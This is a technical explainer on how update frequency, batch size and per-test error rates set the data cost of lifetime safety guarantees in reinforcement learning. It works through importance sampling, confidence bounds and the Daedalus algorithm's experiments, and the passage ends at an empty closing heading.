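# How update frequency, batch size and step size set the cost of a lifetime safety guarantee

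## What does a safety guarantee over a whole sequence of updates promise?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act from the rewards that followed its earlier actions. Many such systems keep learning after they enter service, with the operator repeatedly collecting data from the running system and using it to replace the rule that chooses its actions. Each replacement carries a risk, because a rule that looks better in old data can turn out worse in use. A safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that the chance of installing a rule below some agreed standard is at most, say, 5%. That limit may apply to a single replacement or to the chance of ever installing such a rule over the system's lifetime. A lifetime guarantee is much harder to provide, and how much harder depends on how often the operator updates the rule, how much data each update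 uses and how far each update changes the rule.

In web advertising, for example, software picks an advertisement for each visitor using what it knows about them, then records whether they click. Thomas (2015) studied this task in a doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulator built from the data of a large company whose website receives hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The simulator described each visitor by ten numbers, offered two classes of advertisement and followed each visitor for ten visits, because few people came back more often than that. Choosing between the two classes by coin toss led to a click on 0.27% of visits. A reasonable starting rule raised this to 0.43%, and a better rule that Thomas found with an ordinary learning algorithm raised it to about 0.50%. Because clicks are rare and the gaps between rules are small, it takes a lot of data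 to tell a good rule from a bad one.

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions, possibly at random. A trajectory is one complete run of the policy, here one visitor's ten visits. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so three clicks in ten visits give a return of 0.3. The performance of a policy is its expected return, which here is its click rate. The operator picks a performance floor, and a policy that performs below it counts as unsafe. The obvious floor is the performance of the system's initial policy, though the operator can also raise the floor after each accepted policy. A candidate is a new policy proposed for the next update.

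Here, "safe" means only that a policy's average performance is above the floor, so the policy can still do badly with particular visitors. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything important that the reward leaves out, such as how much an advertisement annoys people.

### Judging a policy before anyone uses it

The operator wants to know how the candidate would perform, but the logs come from the policy in use. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of ad placement by Léon Bottou and colleagues, examines this as a "what if" question about how the system would have performed during data collection if someone had changed it. The usual method is importance sampling, which estimates one policy's performance by reweighting trajectories from another. A recorded action counts for more if the candidate would take it more often than the policy in use did, and for less if the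 candidate would take it less often.

Take two advertisements, A and B, and 1,000 logged visits, with invented click rates of 3% for A and 6% for B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being shown, policy in use | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of being shown, candidate | 40% | 60% |
| Weight (candidate's chance ÷ old chance) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Visits in the log | 800 | 200 |
| Clicks in the log | 24 | 12 |
| Weighted clicks | 12 | 36 |

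The policy in use earned 36 clicks, a rate of 3.6%. The weighted clicks come to 48, so the estimated rate for the candidate is 4.8%. This matches the candidate's true rate (40% of 3% plus 60% of 6%), and the estimate did not require showing any advertisements under the candidate.

Three quarters of the estimate's 48 clicks rest on only 12 real ones, while the other quarter rests on 24, so a few lucky clicks on B would change the estimate a lot. Longer trajectories make this much worse, because the weight of a trajectory is the product of the weights of its actions. Over ten visits, the weight can be as high as 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, and as low as about 0.001. The average weight is still exactly 1, but 88% of trajectories have a weight below 0.22, so the other 12% must bring the average up. The standard deviation of the weight is about 32. A candidate that shows B only 30% of the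 time would reduce it to 0.9.

Thomas saw the same pattern in a gridworld, a toy task in which a program moves around a four-by-four board. With 500,000 trajectories, the weighted returns averaged 0.900, matching the candidate's true performance to three decimals. But about 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68, although no actual return can exceed 1. So with only a handful of trajectories, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

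### One safety test

An estimate this noisy cannot justify an update on its own. The operator needs a lower confidence bound, a number computed from the data that has at most a chosen probability δ of exceeding the true performance. A safety test checks whether that bound is at or above the floor. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) runs the test in four steps.

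1. Split the trajectories into a training part (they use a fifth) and a larger test part.
2. Search the training part for one candidate, preferably the one with the best predicted performance among those likely to pass the test.
3. Compute the lower confidence bound on that candidate's performance from the test part.
4. If the bound is at or above the floor, install the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

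Much depends on the bound in the third step. The same three researchers, in a companion paper, *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), cap every weighted return at some value c before averaging. Capping can only pull the average down, so the result is still a valid lower bound, and it keeps the rare huge weights from ruining the calculation. With n test trajectories, and with m and v for the mean and sample variance of the capped returns, the bound is

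m − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2v·ln(2/δ) / n).

Both subtracted terms shrink as n grows. On a simulated task in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, with 100,000 trajectories and an average weighted return of 0.191, this formula gave a 95% lower bound of 0.154. Hoeffding's inequality, a textbook bound, gave minus 5.8 million because it depends on the largest possible weighted return, which was about 2.5 billion.

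To apply the test to the two-advertisement example, we treat each visit as a separate trajectory, set δ at 5% and the floor at the 3.6% that the policy in use earns, and assume that the click rates in the test data exactly match the table. The largest possible weighted return is 3, so c can be 3. After 10,000 visits, the test part holds 8,000 and the lower bound is 3.5%, so the candidate fails, although it would earn a third more clicks than the policy in use. After 25,000 visits, the test part holds 20,000 and the bound rises to 4.0%, so the candidate passes.

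The guarantee is that the procedure will install a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. With δ = 5%, this does not mean that a policy which has passed is above the floor with 95% confidence. Thomas's counterexample is a procedure that returns "No Solution Found" 95% of the time and otherwise installs any policy at all. It meets the 5% guarantee because it rarely installs anything, but if the floor is higher than any policy can reach, every policy it does install is unsafe.

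The operator tests only one candidate because testing more raises the chance of installing a bad policy. Suppose the operator tests two policies, both truly below the floor, and installs whichever passes. Each test can err with probability 5%, and an error on either one installs a bad policy, so the chance of a bad update can be as high as 10%. A real search covers far more than two policies. Statistical corrections exist, but they all require more data for each test, so choosing one candidate before testing takes less data. The operator splits the data into two parts for a related reason. A search finds policies that suit the data it uses, including chance patterns in that data, and testing on the same trajectories would count those patterns in a policy's favor. When Thomas searched and tested on the same data in preliminary experiments, the error rates were much too high.

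Others have since applied the procedure outside advertising. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply it to language models. They use one part of the data to train a model to be helpful and the other part to compute an upper bound on its expected harmfulness, as scored by a second model trained on human judgements. If the bound is too high, the operator can fall back on the original model. *SNPL* (2025) describes a variant that handles several outcomes and reverts to the baseline policy if the lower bound for any protected outcome falls below zero.

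### From one update to all of them

So far δ has been the ceiling on the per-update failure probability, the chance that a given update installs a policy below the floor. Someone who updates a system every day for a year will probably care more about the lifetime failure probability, the chance that at least one of the 365 updates installs such a policy. The failure budget is the highest lifetime failure probability the operator will accept.

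The union bound is the simplest way to get from a per-test guarantee to a lifetime guarantee. It says that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so for k tests at level δ, the lifetime failure probability is at most kδ, capped at 1. The bound holds however the tests depend on one another, which matters here because the result of each test decides which policy collects the data for the next.

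Daedalus, the 2015 algorithm that repeats the safety test for as long as the system runs, guarantees only that each update, whether the first or the hundredth, has at most a probability δ of being unsafe. Thomas states that over k updates, the ceiling on the chance of at least one unsafe update is the smaller of 1 and kδ. (The version in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* gives 2δ for k updates, evidently a misprint.) At 5% per test, the ceiling is 50% after ten tests and 100% after twenty, when it no longer limits the risk.

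A system that tests a new policy every day runs twenty tests in under three weeks. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes a coding model that the company retrains on its users' interactions, with a new version every five hours. At that pace, a 5% test on each version would use up the 100% in a little over four days.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, point out that if every test is allowed the same failure probability δ, the sum of these probabilities exceeds one after finitely many tests, and a lifetime guarantee based on that sum is vacuous. They instead fix a total failure budget first and give each test a share of it as its δ, so that the shares never add up to more than the budget. The shares have to get small, and a test with a smaller δ needs more data. Their guarantee also includes a separate allowance for the possibility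 that the first policy was unsafe, because the tests don't cover that policy.

Failure may still be unlikely after twenty tests, even though the union bound gives a ceiling of 100%. The bound adds up the separate chances as if no two failures ever occurred in the same run of updates. If each test draws on fresh data, so that its 5% limit holds whatever happened before, the chance of at least one failure in twenty is at most 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The true figure may be far lower, because a candidate that is above the floor cannot cause a failure, whatever the test result. As Tangri and Calliess point out, a wrong bound also does no harm when the test rejects the candidate anyway.

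The bounds also tend to be conservative. Thomas drew samples from a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns, and computed 95% lower bounds in a million trials. The bounds that use no approximation were never wrong, though they could have been wrong 5% of the time. An operator still can't assume a low failure rate, because the rate depends on how many bad candidates the learning algorithm will propose, and nobody knows that in advance.

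### The world has to hold still

All of these guarantees assume stationarity, meaning that the new policy will act in the same environment that produced the data. For the advertising system, the mix of visitors and their taste in advertisements must stay the same from one trajectory to the next. Thomas gives two examples where this assumption fails. A robot's joints wear, so last year's data no longer match how the robot behaves. Bacteria become resistant to a drug, so old patient records make the drug look more effective than it now is. In both cases the lower bound can be too high by any amount, and choosing a smaller δ does not fix this.

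Later work still relies on the assumption. Chittepu and colleagues assume that their models' prompts come from one fixed distribution, and Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics as one of the limits of their method. The assumption also complicates the choice of how often to update. According to a footnote in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day because the world changes. The longer an operator collects data for a test, the older the oldest of that data becomes.

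### Testing often or waiting for data

With frequent tests, an operator can deploy a good candidate early, but each test uses only a small batch of new trajectories and adds its δ to the lifetime sum whether or not the candidate passes. In the two-advertisement example, an operator who tested after 10,000 visits would have used up 5% of lifetime risk and kept the old policy. If the operator had waited for 25,000 visits, the candidate would have passed its first test for the same 5%. But visitors would have seen the old policy during those extra 15,000 visits, and it would have earned about 180 fewer clicks than the candidate.

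## How much does each additional safety test cost?

Each safety test uses part of the failure budget, because a bad candidate might pass it. It also uses trajectories, which leaves fewer for the other tests if every test needs a fresh batch. We can compare these two effects through the half-width, the distance between the average return in the test data and the lower confidence bound. A candidate passes only if its average return exceeds the floor by at least the half-width, so a larger half-width makes the operator miss more real improvements.

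Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest half-width. For n independent returns between 0 and 1 and a failure probability of δ′ for the test, it is

√(ln(1/δ′) / (2n)).

Now suppose that the operator has N trajectories and a failure budget of δ, and plans K tests. With equal shares, each test gets N/K trajectories and a failure probability of δ/K. By the union bound, the lifetime failure probability is then at most K times δ/K, which is δ. Putting the two shares into Hoeffding's formula gives a half-width of

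√(K · ln(K/δ) / (2N)).

The K in front of the logarithm comes from splitting the data, and the K inside it comes from splitting the failure budget. The table shows both effects for 100,000 test trajectories and a failure budget of 5%. It assumes that the candidate itself generated the trajectories, in a simulator or a small trial, so they need no reweighting.

| Tests | Trajectories per test | Failure probability per test | Half-width | Widening from splitting the data | Widening from splitting the budget |
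|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.004 | none | none |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.016 | 3.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.062 | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.005% | 0.22 | 32 times | 1.8 times |

With 100 tests, splitting the data makes the half-width 10 times larger, and splitting the budget multiplies it by only another 1.6. If the operator gave up the lifetime guarantee and ran all 100 tests at 5%, the half-width would still be 0.039. So with a bound like Hoeffding's, frequent testing widens the half-width mainly because each test gets less data. Splitting the budget matters less because the half-width depends on the budget only through a logarithm. A test at 0.05% needs only 2.5 times as many trajectories as a test at 5% to reach the same half-width.

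We can also ask how many useful tests the operator can afford. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, study software that modifies itself and must pass a statistical test before each change. They give a batch size that is large enough for a real improvement to pass with a chosen probability. For returns between 0 and 1, a candidate that is better than the floor by g passes with probability at least 1 − β if the batch has more than

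(√ln(1/δ′) + √ln(1/β))² / (2g²)

trajectories. Suppose that each candidate is 0.05 above the floor and the operator wants it to pass at least 80% of the time. A test at 5% then needs about 1,800 trajectories, so 100,000 trajectories are enough for 55 tests. If the tests have to share a lifetime budget of 5%, they are enough for 34.

### Bounds for reweighted returns

An operator usually tests a candidate policy on reweighted trajectories from the policy in use. Hoeffding's half-width then grows with the largest possible weighted return, which is about 10 billion in a ten-step example from *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021). The factors in the table stay the same, but they multiply a half-width that is already too large to be useful.

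The empirical Bernstein bound on capped returns is usually much tighter. With the cap c and the variance v as before, its half-width is the sum of two terms, 7c·ln(2/δ′) / (3(n − 1)) and √(2v·ln(2/δ′) / n). The second term scales with batch size as Hoeffding's half-width does, so a batch 100 times smaller makes it 10 times larger. The first term becomes about 100 times larger, and in small batches it is the bigger of the two. The failure probability still enters only through a logarithm, so lowering it from 5% to 0.05% takes about 2.2 times as many trajectories per test.

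Chebyshev's inequality has a very different price. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, use a one-sided version of it, known as Cantelli's inequality. If V is the variance of a weighted return, the half-width is

√(V·(1 − δ′) / (δ′·n)).

The batch has to grow roughly as 1/δ′, because there is no logarithm here. If the operator divides the budget among K tests, each one needs about K times as much data as a single test that uses the whole budget, so all K together need about K² times as much. For 100 tests, that is 10,000 times the data.

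The data requirement grows in the same way for safe policy gradients, which are methods that repeatedly move a policy a small step in the direction that seems to improve it fastest. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) derives how many trajectories each step needs to have a probability of at least 1 − δ′ of not making the policy worse. When Chebyshev's inequality is used to limit the error in the estimated direction, this batch size is proportional to 1/δ′. The paper's main theorem accepts any valid limit on the error, so a sharper inequality would reduce the number of trajectories needed for a small δ′.

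Metelli and colleagues chose Cantelli's inequality, a Chebyshev-type bound, because it only requires the variance to be finite. Hoeffding's inequality requires a largest possible weight, which doesn't always exist. For example, if a policy draws its actions from a bell curve and the candidate's bell curve is wider, the weights have no upper limit. Metelli and colleagues also consider Bernstein's inequality hard to apply, because very large weights are too common. Capping the weighted returns also avoids the problem and keeps the logarithm, but it underestimates the candidate's return.

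The next table compares the three bounds on the example with advertisements A and B, in which the candidate's click rate is 0.048 and the floor is 0.036. The operator has 100,000 test visits and a failure budget of 5%. The largest weighted return is 3 and the variance is 0.112.

| | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Chebyshev (Cantelli) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width with 1 test | 0.0116 | 0.0031 | 0.0046 |
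| Half-width with 10 tests | 0.049 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Half-width with 100 tests | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Half-width with 1,000 tests | 0.67 | 0.90 | 4.7 |
| Widening from splitting the data among 100 tests | 10 times | 17 times | 10 times |
| Further widening from splitting the budget among 100 tests | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 10 times |
| Data needed per test at 0.05%, relative to 5% | 2.5 times | 2.2 times | about 100 times |
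| Largest number of tests at which the candidate still passes | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The last row assumes, as before, that the click rates in the test data exactly match the true ones. The Chebyshev column is optimistic because it uses the true variance, which a real operator wouldn't know. Metelli and colleagues replace the true variance with an upper limit based on how much the two policies differ. Here that limit is 2, which would make every half-width in the column about four times larger.

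Chebyshev's inequality does better than Hoeffding's for a single test but is by far the worst of the three for 100 tests. With Chebyshev's inequality, splitting the budget loosens the bound as much as splitting the data does. An operator who wants a lifetime guarantee over many updates should therefore avoid it if a bound with a logarithm is available.

The Bernstein bound is the best of the three up to 100 tests, but at 100 tests its first term makes up more than half of the half-width. With 1,000 tests, each on 100 visits, the first term alone is 0.75 and the bound is worse than Hoeffding's. Small batches loosen the bound even more when the weighted returns have a long tail. In the experiment with the underpowered car, Thomas and colleagues found that the best cap for 100,000 trajectories was around 100. With the same cap, a batch of 1,000 and a failure probability of 0.05%, the first term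 would be about 1.9, although no policy's performance can exceed 1. The operator could lower the cap, but this would reduce the candidate's estimated performance further.

The data requirements are large in realistic applications. In an advertising simulator with trajectories of 20 visits, Thomas and colleagues compared a policy that earned 0.0765 clicks per trajectory with a candidate that earned 0.086. They needed 2 million trajectories to raise the candidate's 95% lower bound above the old policy's performance. With the same cap, a bound with a 0.05% error rate would take about 4.5 million. At 300,000 trajectories a day, one test would take about a week at a 5% error rate and 15 days at 0.05%. A hundred tests would take almost two years without a lifetime guarantee and about four years with one.

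### Paying for rejected candidates

A test uses up its share of the budget even if it rejects the candidate, because the share accounts for the chance, before anyone sees the data, that a bad candidate will pass. If each rejection returned its share to the budget, the operator could keep testing bad candidates at 5% until one passed by luck. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) calculates how quickly this happens when every candidate is bad and each has the full permitted chance of passing. The probability that at least one has passed exceeds one half after 14 tests at 5%, or after 139 tests at 0.5%.

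Wu and colleagues therefore count every test started, including interrupted ones. Their procedure sets aside each test's share of the lifetime risk budget before revealing any test data, and restarting the software must not reset the count. In a short demonstration with an image classifier and a budget of 5%, the first change passed a test at 2.5% and the second failed a test at 0.83%. Together the two tests used 3.33 percentage points of the budget, leaving 1.67 for later tests.

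The simple union bound also uses up part of δ on tests that the candidate passes, but this isn't strictly necessary. If the accepted candidate was above the floor, the test could not have caused a failure, so the operator can give that test's share of δ to the next one. If the candidate was below the floor, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and saving the share would not help. *The Online Closure Principle* (2022) describes an extreme version of this idea, in which every test runs at the full δ until the first rejection, after which nothing is left for later tests. This would suit an operator whose candidates almost always pass, but a single unlucky batch would end all further updates. Tangri and Calliess adapt a less extreme rule, which gives each test a share of its own.

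### An unknown number of tests

The operator has to know the maximum number of tests in advance to give every test an equal share. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) notes this for medical trials that keep adding treatments. A system that may run indefinitely has no maximum number of tests, so its shares have to shrink toward zero.

One schedule that Wu and colleagues use gives the kth test a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). With a total budget δ of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The shares never add up to more than δ, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so consecutive terms partly cancel when added.

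The 100th test gets only 0.0005%, a hundredth of what it would get if the operator had planned exactly 100 tests and divided the budget equally. It therefore needs 1.6 times as much data as under the equal split if the operator uses Hoeffding's inequality, and about 100 times as much with Chebyshev's.

Other schedules shrink more slowly. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), which repeatedly checks the safety margins of automatic controllers, uses

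δ / (2.11·(k + 1)·ln²(k + 1)).

Under this schedule, test number 100 gets about 0.0011%, more than twice its previous share, while the first test's share barely changes. But with Hoeffding's inequality, doubling the share reduces the batch by only about 7%. The exact schedule makes little difference as long as the bound depends on the logarithm of the share.

If the operator cannot collect larger batches for later tests, the shrinking shares make those tests miss more real improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated this for an artificial task in which every observation is either +1 or −1, the average is 0.10 in the candidate's favor, and a test can use at most 512 observations. At the 5% level, their test accepts this improvement 28.7% of the time. At the level their schedule gives to the tenth test, about 0.045%, it does so only 4.6% of the time. Their choice of test is partly responsible,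 but no test at that level could accept the improvement more than 14.6% of the time.

They also prove a limit on the expected number of candidates that an endless sequence of tests can accept. Suppose no batch is ever more than B times as likely with the real candidate as with one that brings no improvement. A test with failure probability δ′ then accepts the real candidate with probability at most B·δ′. Since the failure probabilities of all tests add up to at most δ, the expected number of accepted candidates is at most B·δ, even if every candidate is good. This limit can be very high in practice. For the artificial task with 512 observations, B is about 10²¹, so the operator would notice the falling acceptance rate long before reaching the limit. Larger batches for later tests can keep the acceptance rate from falling and avoid the limit.

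### How loose is the union bound?

The union bound's ceiling of kδ is higher than 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, the ceiling for independent tests. Thomas (2017) notes in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* that kδ may not be tight for Daedalus and that it remains to be shown whether the lower ceiling holds. The lower ceiling is in doubt because the algorithm chooses all of its candidates using the same growing set of training trajectories, so the tests are not independent.

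The lower ceiling can hold despite shared training data. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* proves it for any way of choosing candidates, including one that depends on all earlier results, provided that each test uses new data and its failure probability holds given everything that happened before. Daedalus doesn't meet this condition because, after a rejection, it reuses the old test trajectories in the next test. Its operator can therefore rely only on the kδ ceiling.

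The union bound and the formula for independent tests give very different results for many tests at 5% each, but nearly the same result when the operator divides a small error budget among the tests. For 100 tests at 0.05% each, the union bound gives 5% and the formula for independent tests gives 4.88%. If the tests were independent, the operator could run each one at 0.0513% instead of 0.05%, which would save about 0.3% of the data under Hoeffding's inequality.

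The union bound wastes more of the error allowance by reserving some for good candidates. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) describes a method that tries to reserve it only for bad ones, but its guarantee requires independent tests. If an operator somehow knew that at most 10 of 100 candidates would be below the floor, each test could run at an error level of 0.5% instead of 0.05%. Each test would then need about 30% less data under Hoeffding's inequality and about 90% less under Chebyshev's.

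## How does the Daedalus algorithm time its updates, and what did its experiments find?

Daedalus proposes and tests one candidate after every β new trajectories, where β is a number the operator chooses. A run of N trajectories allows N/β tests, so a larger β means more new data before each test and fewer tests.

### One round of Daedalus

Between rounds, the algorithm keeps a list of accepted policies, a training set and a test set. The list starts with only the initial policy, and both sets start empty. In Thomas and colleagues' pseudocode, each round goes as follows.

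1. Estimate the performance of every policy on the list from the training set, and pick the policy with the highest estimate.
2. Run that policy for β trajectories. Put one fifth of them, rounded up, in the training set and the rest in the test set.
3. Search the training set for one candidate, and compute a lower confidence bound on its performance from the test set.
4. If the bound is at or above the floor, and the candidate's estimated performance is higher than that of every policy on the list, add the candidate to the list and empty the test set.
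5. Otherwise, leave the list and the test set as they are. Either way, start the next round.

The performance estimates come from weighted importance sampling, which divides the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories. This makes the estimates slightly biased but much less variable. In the two-advertisement example, if the policy in use happens to show B 250 times in 1,000 visits instead of the expected 200, ordinary importance sampling estimates the candidate's click rate at 5.6%, while the weighted version gives 5.0%, closer to the true 4.8%. A poor estimate can lead the algorithm to use a worse policy than necessary, but it can't break the safety guarantee, because every policy on the list except the first has passed a test. For the same reason, the algorithm can return to an older policy without retesting it, as long as the floor hasn't moved.

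The search in step 3 estimates which policies are likely to pass by predicting the lower bound each would get from a test set of the current size. If no predicted bound is high enough to pass, the search picks the policy with the highest one. With a small test set, this favors cautious policies that resemble the ones that collected the data, because their bounds are tighter.

In the pseudocode by Thomas and colleagues, the test set grows until the algorithm accepts a candidate, although they describe test sets as always being of size β. With β = 100, the first test uses 80 trajectories, and if the first three candidates fail, the fourth uses 320. The algorithm empties the test set only after it accepts a candidate, so the next test uses 80 again.

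A rejection in Daedalus therefore uses up no data, because only acceptances divide the data. The calculations in the previous section instead divided N trajectories equally among K tests, which caused most of the loosening in the bounds. After ten rejections in a row, Daedalus's test set is as large as if those tests had never taken place, but the operator has used up ten tests' worth of failure probability.

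### The advice to keep β small

Some applications dictate β. If not, Thomas and colleagues advise making it as small as possible while still letting the algorithm finish its computations in the available time. Ideally, they would use β = 1. (The pseudocode can't actually do this. One fifth of a trajectory, rounded up, is one trajectory, so all the data would go to the training set and the test set would stay empty. The operator would have to send every fifth trajectory to the training set instead.)

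This advice makes sense for a guarantee that covers one update at a time. Each round's limit of δ holds for any β and any number of earlier rounds. A candidate tested too early will probably fail, but its test data will remain available for the next test. If it passes, the operator gets the improvement sooner. The only drawback of a small β is computing time, since every round searches again through many possible policies.

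Daedalus can work with any batch size because it doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever change. Conservative policy iteration, a method from 2002, guarantees progress with high probability, and it fixes in advance how many trajectories this takes. When Thomas and colleagues tried it on their simplest task, a single policy change required more trajectories than their longest run on that task.

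In the dissertation, Thomas instead assumes that the application determines β, and sets it to roughly the amount of data that would arrive between updates anyway. For digital marketing this is 25,000 trajectories, a week of data from a small company. A batch that large can span changes in the environment. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) examined about 300,000 trajectories collected over several days from the website of a hotel and entertainment company. The estimated click rate of a new policy started at 10%, fell to nearly zero and then rose most of the way back. The paper also restates Daedalus, with the original advice to keep β small.

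Following the advice weakens a lifetime guarantee. The lifetime ceiling for k rounds is min(1, kδ), and k is N/β, so halving β doubles the ceiling until it reaches 100%. With δ = 5%, that happens after 20 trajectories if β = 1 and after 500,000 if β = 25,000.

The 2015 paper misprinted the upper bound on this risk as min(1, 2δ), which hid how the risk grows with the number of rounds. If that bound were right, a thousand rounds would carry no more risk than two, and there would be no reason to limit the number of tests even under a lifetime guarantee. A reader, Dohyun P. Kim, noticed the mistake, and Thomas corrected the bound to min(1, kδ) in the erratum dated April 17, 2017. The restatement by Theocharous and colleagues has the correct formula.

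Newer guarantees can have the same form. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and flying robots, considers a policy that starts out safe and changes K times. The policy stays in or near the safe region with probability at least 1 − Kδ, so this guarantee also weakens in proportion to the number of updates.

### Three tasks and three bounds

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated tasks, with δ = 5% throughout.

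The first was a four-by-four gridworld. The program starts in one corner and has ten moves to reach the opposite one, with a penalty for every move. It begins with a handmade policy that almost always gets there in time but scores only 0.22 on the scale from 0 to 1. Thomas used a harder version of this gridworld to study importance sampling, and in that version even well-tuned ordinary learning algorithms took surprisingly long to find a good policy.

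The second task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. The third was digital marketing, using a simulator built from a large company's data. As Theocharous and colleagues describe it, the simulator represents each user by 31 numbers, and the policy chooses between two classes of advertisement on each of 20 visits. When the policy picks either class with equal probability, users click on about 0.38% of visits. At that rate, if clicks are independent, about 93% of trajectories contain no clicks, and a batch of 50 trajectories contains about four.

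| | Gridworld | Mountain Car | Digital marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 100 | 50 | 50, later 100 and 500 |
| Trajectories per run | 1,400 | 900 | 3,000 |
| Runs per version of the algorithm | 100 | 100 | 10 |

The floor was an estimate of the initial policy's performance. In a simulator, the operator can make this estimate as accurate as necessary by running the initial policy many times. On a live system, the floor could also be wrong, and δ doesn't cover that error. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes an algorithm that allows for this error by switching to a new policy only if a lower bound on the new policy's performance exceeds an upper bound on the current policy's performance. Each bound can fail with probability δ, so the chance of a bad switch at any one time is at most 2δ. Like Daedalus's guarantee, this one applies at a single time and doesn't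 cover the whole run.

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the lower bound.

The exact method applied the empirical Bernstein bound to capped returns, with one twentieth of the data set aside to choose the cap. Its only assumption is that the environment is stationary.

Student's t-test assumes that the average weighted return follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for very large batches. In smaller batches, the long tail of the weighted returns usually makes the bound too cautious, but can also make it too high.

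The bootstrap draws 2,000 samples with replacement from the existing data and averages each one. The lower bound is close to the value that 5% of these averages fall below, after corrections for bias and skew.

The t-test and the bootstrap give tighter bounds than the exact method, but their error rates are only approximately 5%. In Thomas's trials on long-tailed samples, the exact method was never wrong. The t-test's error rate started low and rose toward 5% as the samples got larger. The bootstrap's was slightly above 5%, so the ceiling of kδ is only approximate with the bootstrap.

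Daedalus learned much faster with tighter bounds, needing the most trajectories with the exact bound and the fewest with the bootstrap on all three tasks. With the bootstrap, it could install better policies after as few as 50 trajectories. In the gridworld and Mountain Car, it found nearly optimal policies within hundreds of trajectories. Using cross-validation to keep the first candidates close to the initial policy helped early on. In the dissertation's longer marketing runs, with batches of 25,000, Daedalus found much better policies within 100,000 trajectories.

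### What a lifetime guarantee would have cost

The next table applies the lifetime ceiling to the published runs. It also shows how much more data each test would have needed if the operator had run each of the k tests at 5%/k to keep the lifetime failure probability to at most 5%.

| | Gridworld | Mountain Car | Digital marketing (dissertation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories ÷ β | 1,400 ÷ 100 | 900 ÷ 50 | 100,000 ÷ 25,000 |
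| Tests | 14 | 18 | 4 |
| Lifetime ceiling at 5% per test | 70% | 90% | 20% |
| Failure probability per test for a 5% lifetime ceiling | 0.36% | 0.28% | 1.25% |
| Data needed per test, exact bound | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Data needed per test, t-test | 2.7 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |

The table leaves out the shorter marketing runs because Thomas and colleagues don't say when β changed. Even with β = 500 throughout, 3,000 trajectories would mean six tests and a ceiling of 30%.

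The factors for the exact bound come from ln(2/δ′) in its formula, which rises from 3.69 to 6.33 in the gridworld. The t-test's factors, calculated here for large batches, are higher, but the t-test still needs less data overall.

These factors would have mattered in runs as short as the published ones. In a separate Mountain Car experiment with a single batch and a single test, the exact bound allowed an improvement with 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation. At an error probability of 0.28% instead of 5%, equally tight bounds would take about 1,600 trajectories, or 710 with cross-validation. The published runs ended at 900 trajectories, so with the exact bound and a 5% lifetime budget, the first improvement might have come near the end of the run or not at all.

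With β = 1, the gridworld run would contain 1,400 tests, each with an allowed error rate of 0.0036%. The exact bound would then need about 3 times as much data as it does for a test at 5%. This is less than twice what it needs for a lifetime guarantee with β = 100, despite 100 times as many tests. The increase is small because the bound depends on the logarithm of the allowed error rate and because Daedalus keeps its test data after a rejection.

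The bootstrap has a different problem, because its 2,000 averages are too few for a lifetime guarantee. For a 5% bound, it uses roughly the hundredth-lowest average. A 0.0036% bound would lie below the lowest, and the operator would need at least 28,000 averages to have even one at that level. Those extra averages would add computing time, which was already the reason for not using β = 1.

Failures in the experiments were much rarer than the ceilings allowed. In the gridworld and in digital marketing, Daedalus never accepted a policy below the floor. In Mountain Car, the error rate was below 0.6% for every version of the algorithm.

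Zero failures in 100 gridworld runs is strong evidence that failures were unlikely on that task. With 95% confidence, each version's lifetime failure probability was below about 3%, while the union bound only limits it to 70%. A likely reason is that the initial policy was easy to beat, so few candidates were below the floor. The marketing result is much weaker evidence, because zero failures in ten runs is compatible with a lifetime failure probability as high as 26%.

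The Mountain Car error rate, between zero and 0.6%, is presumably the share of individual tests that went wrong. It can't be the share of runs, because each version had only 100 runs and a single run with a bad policy would already be 1%. Over 18 tests, an error rate of 0.6% could add up to a lifetime failure probability of almost 11%, which is far below the 90% ceiling but above a lifetime budget of 5%.

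### Better policies collect better data

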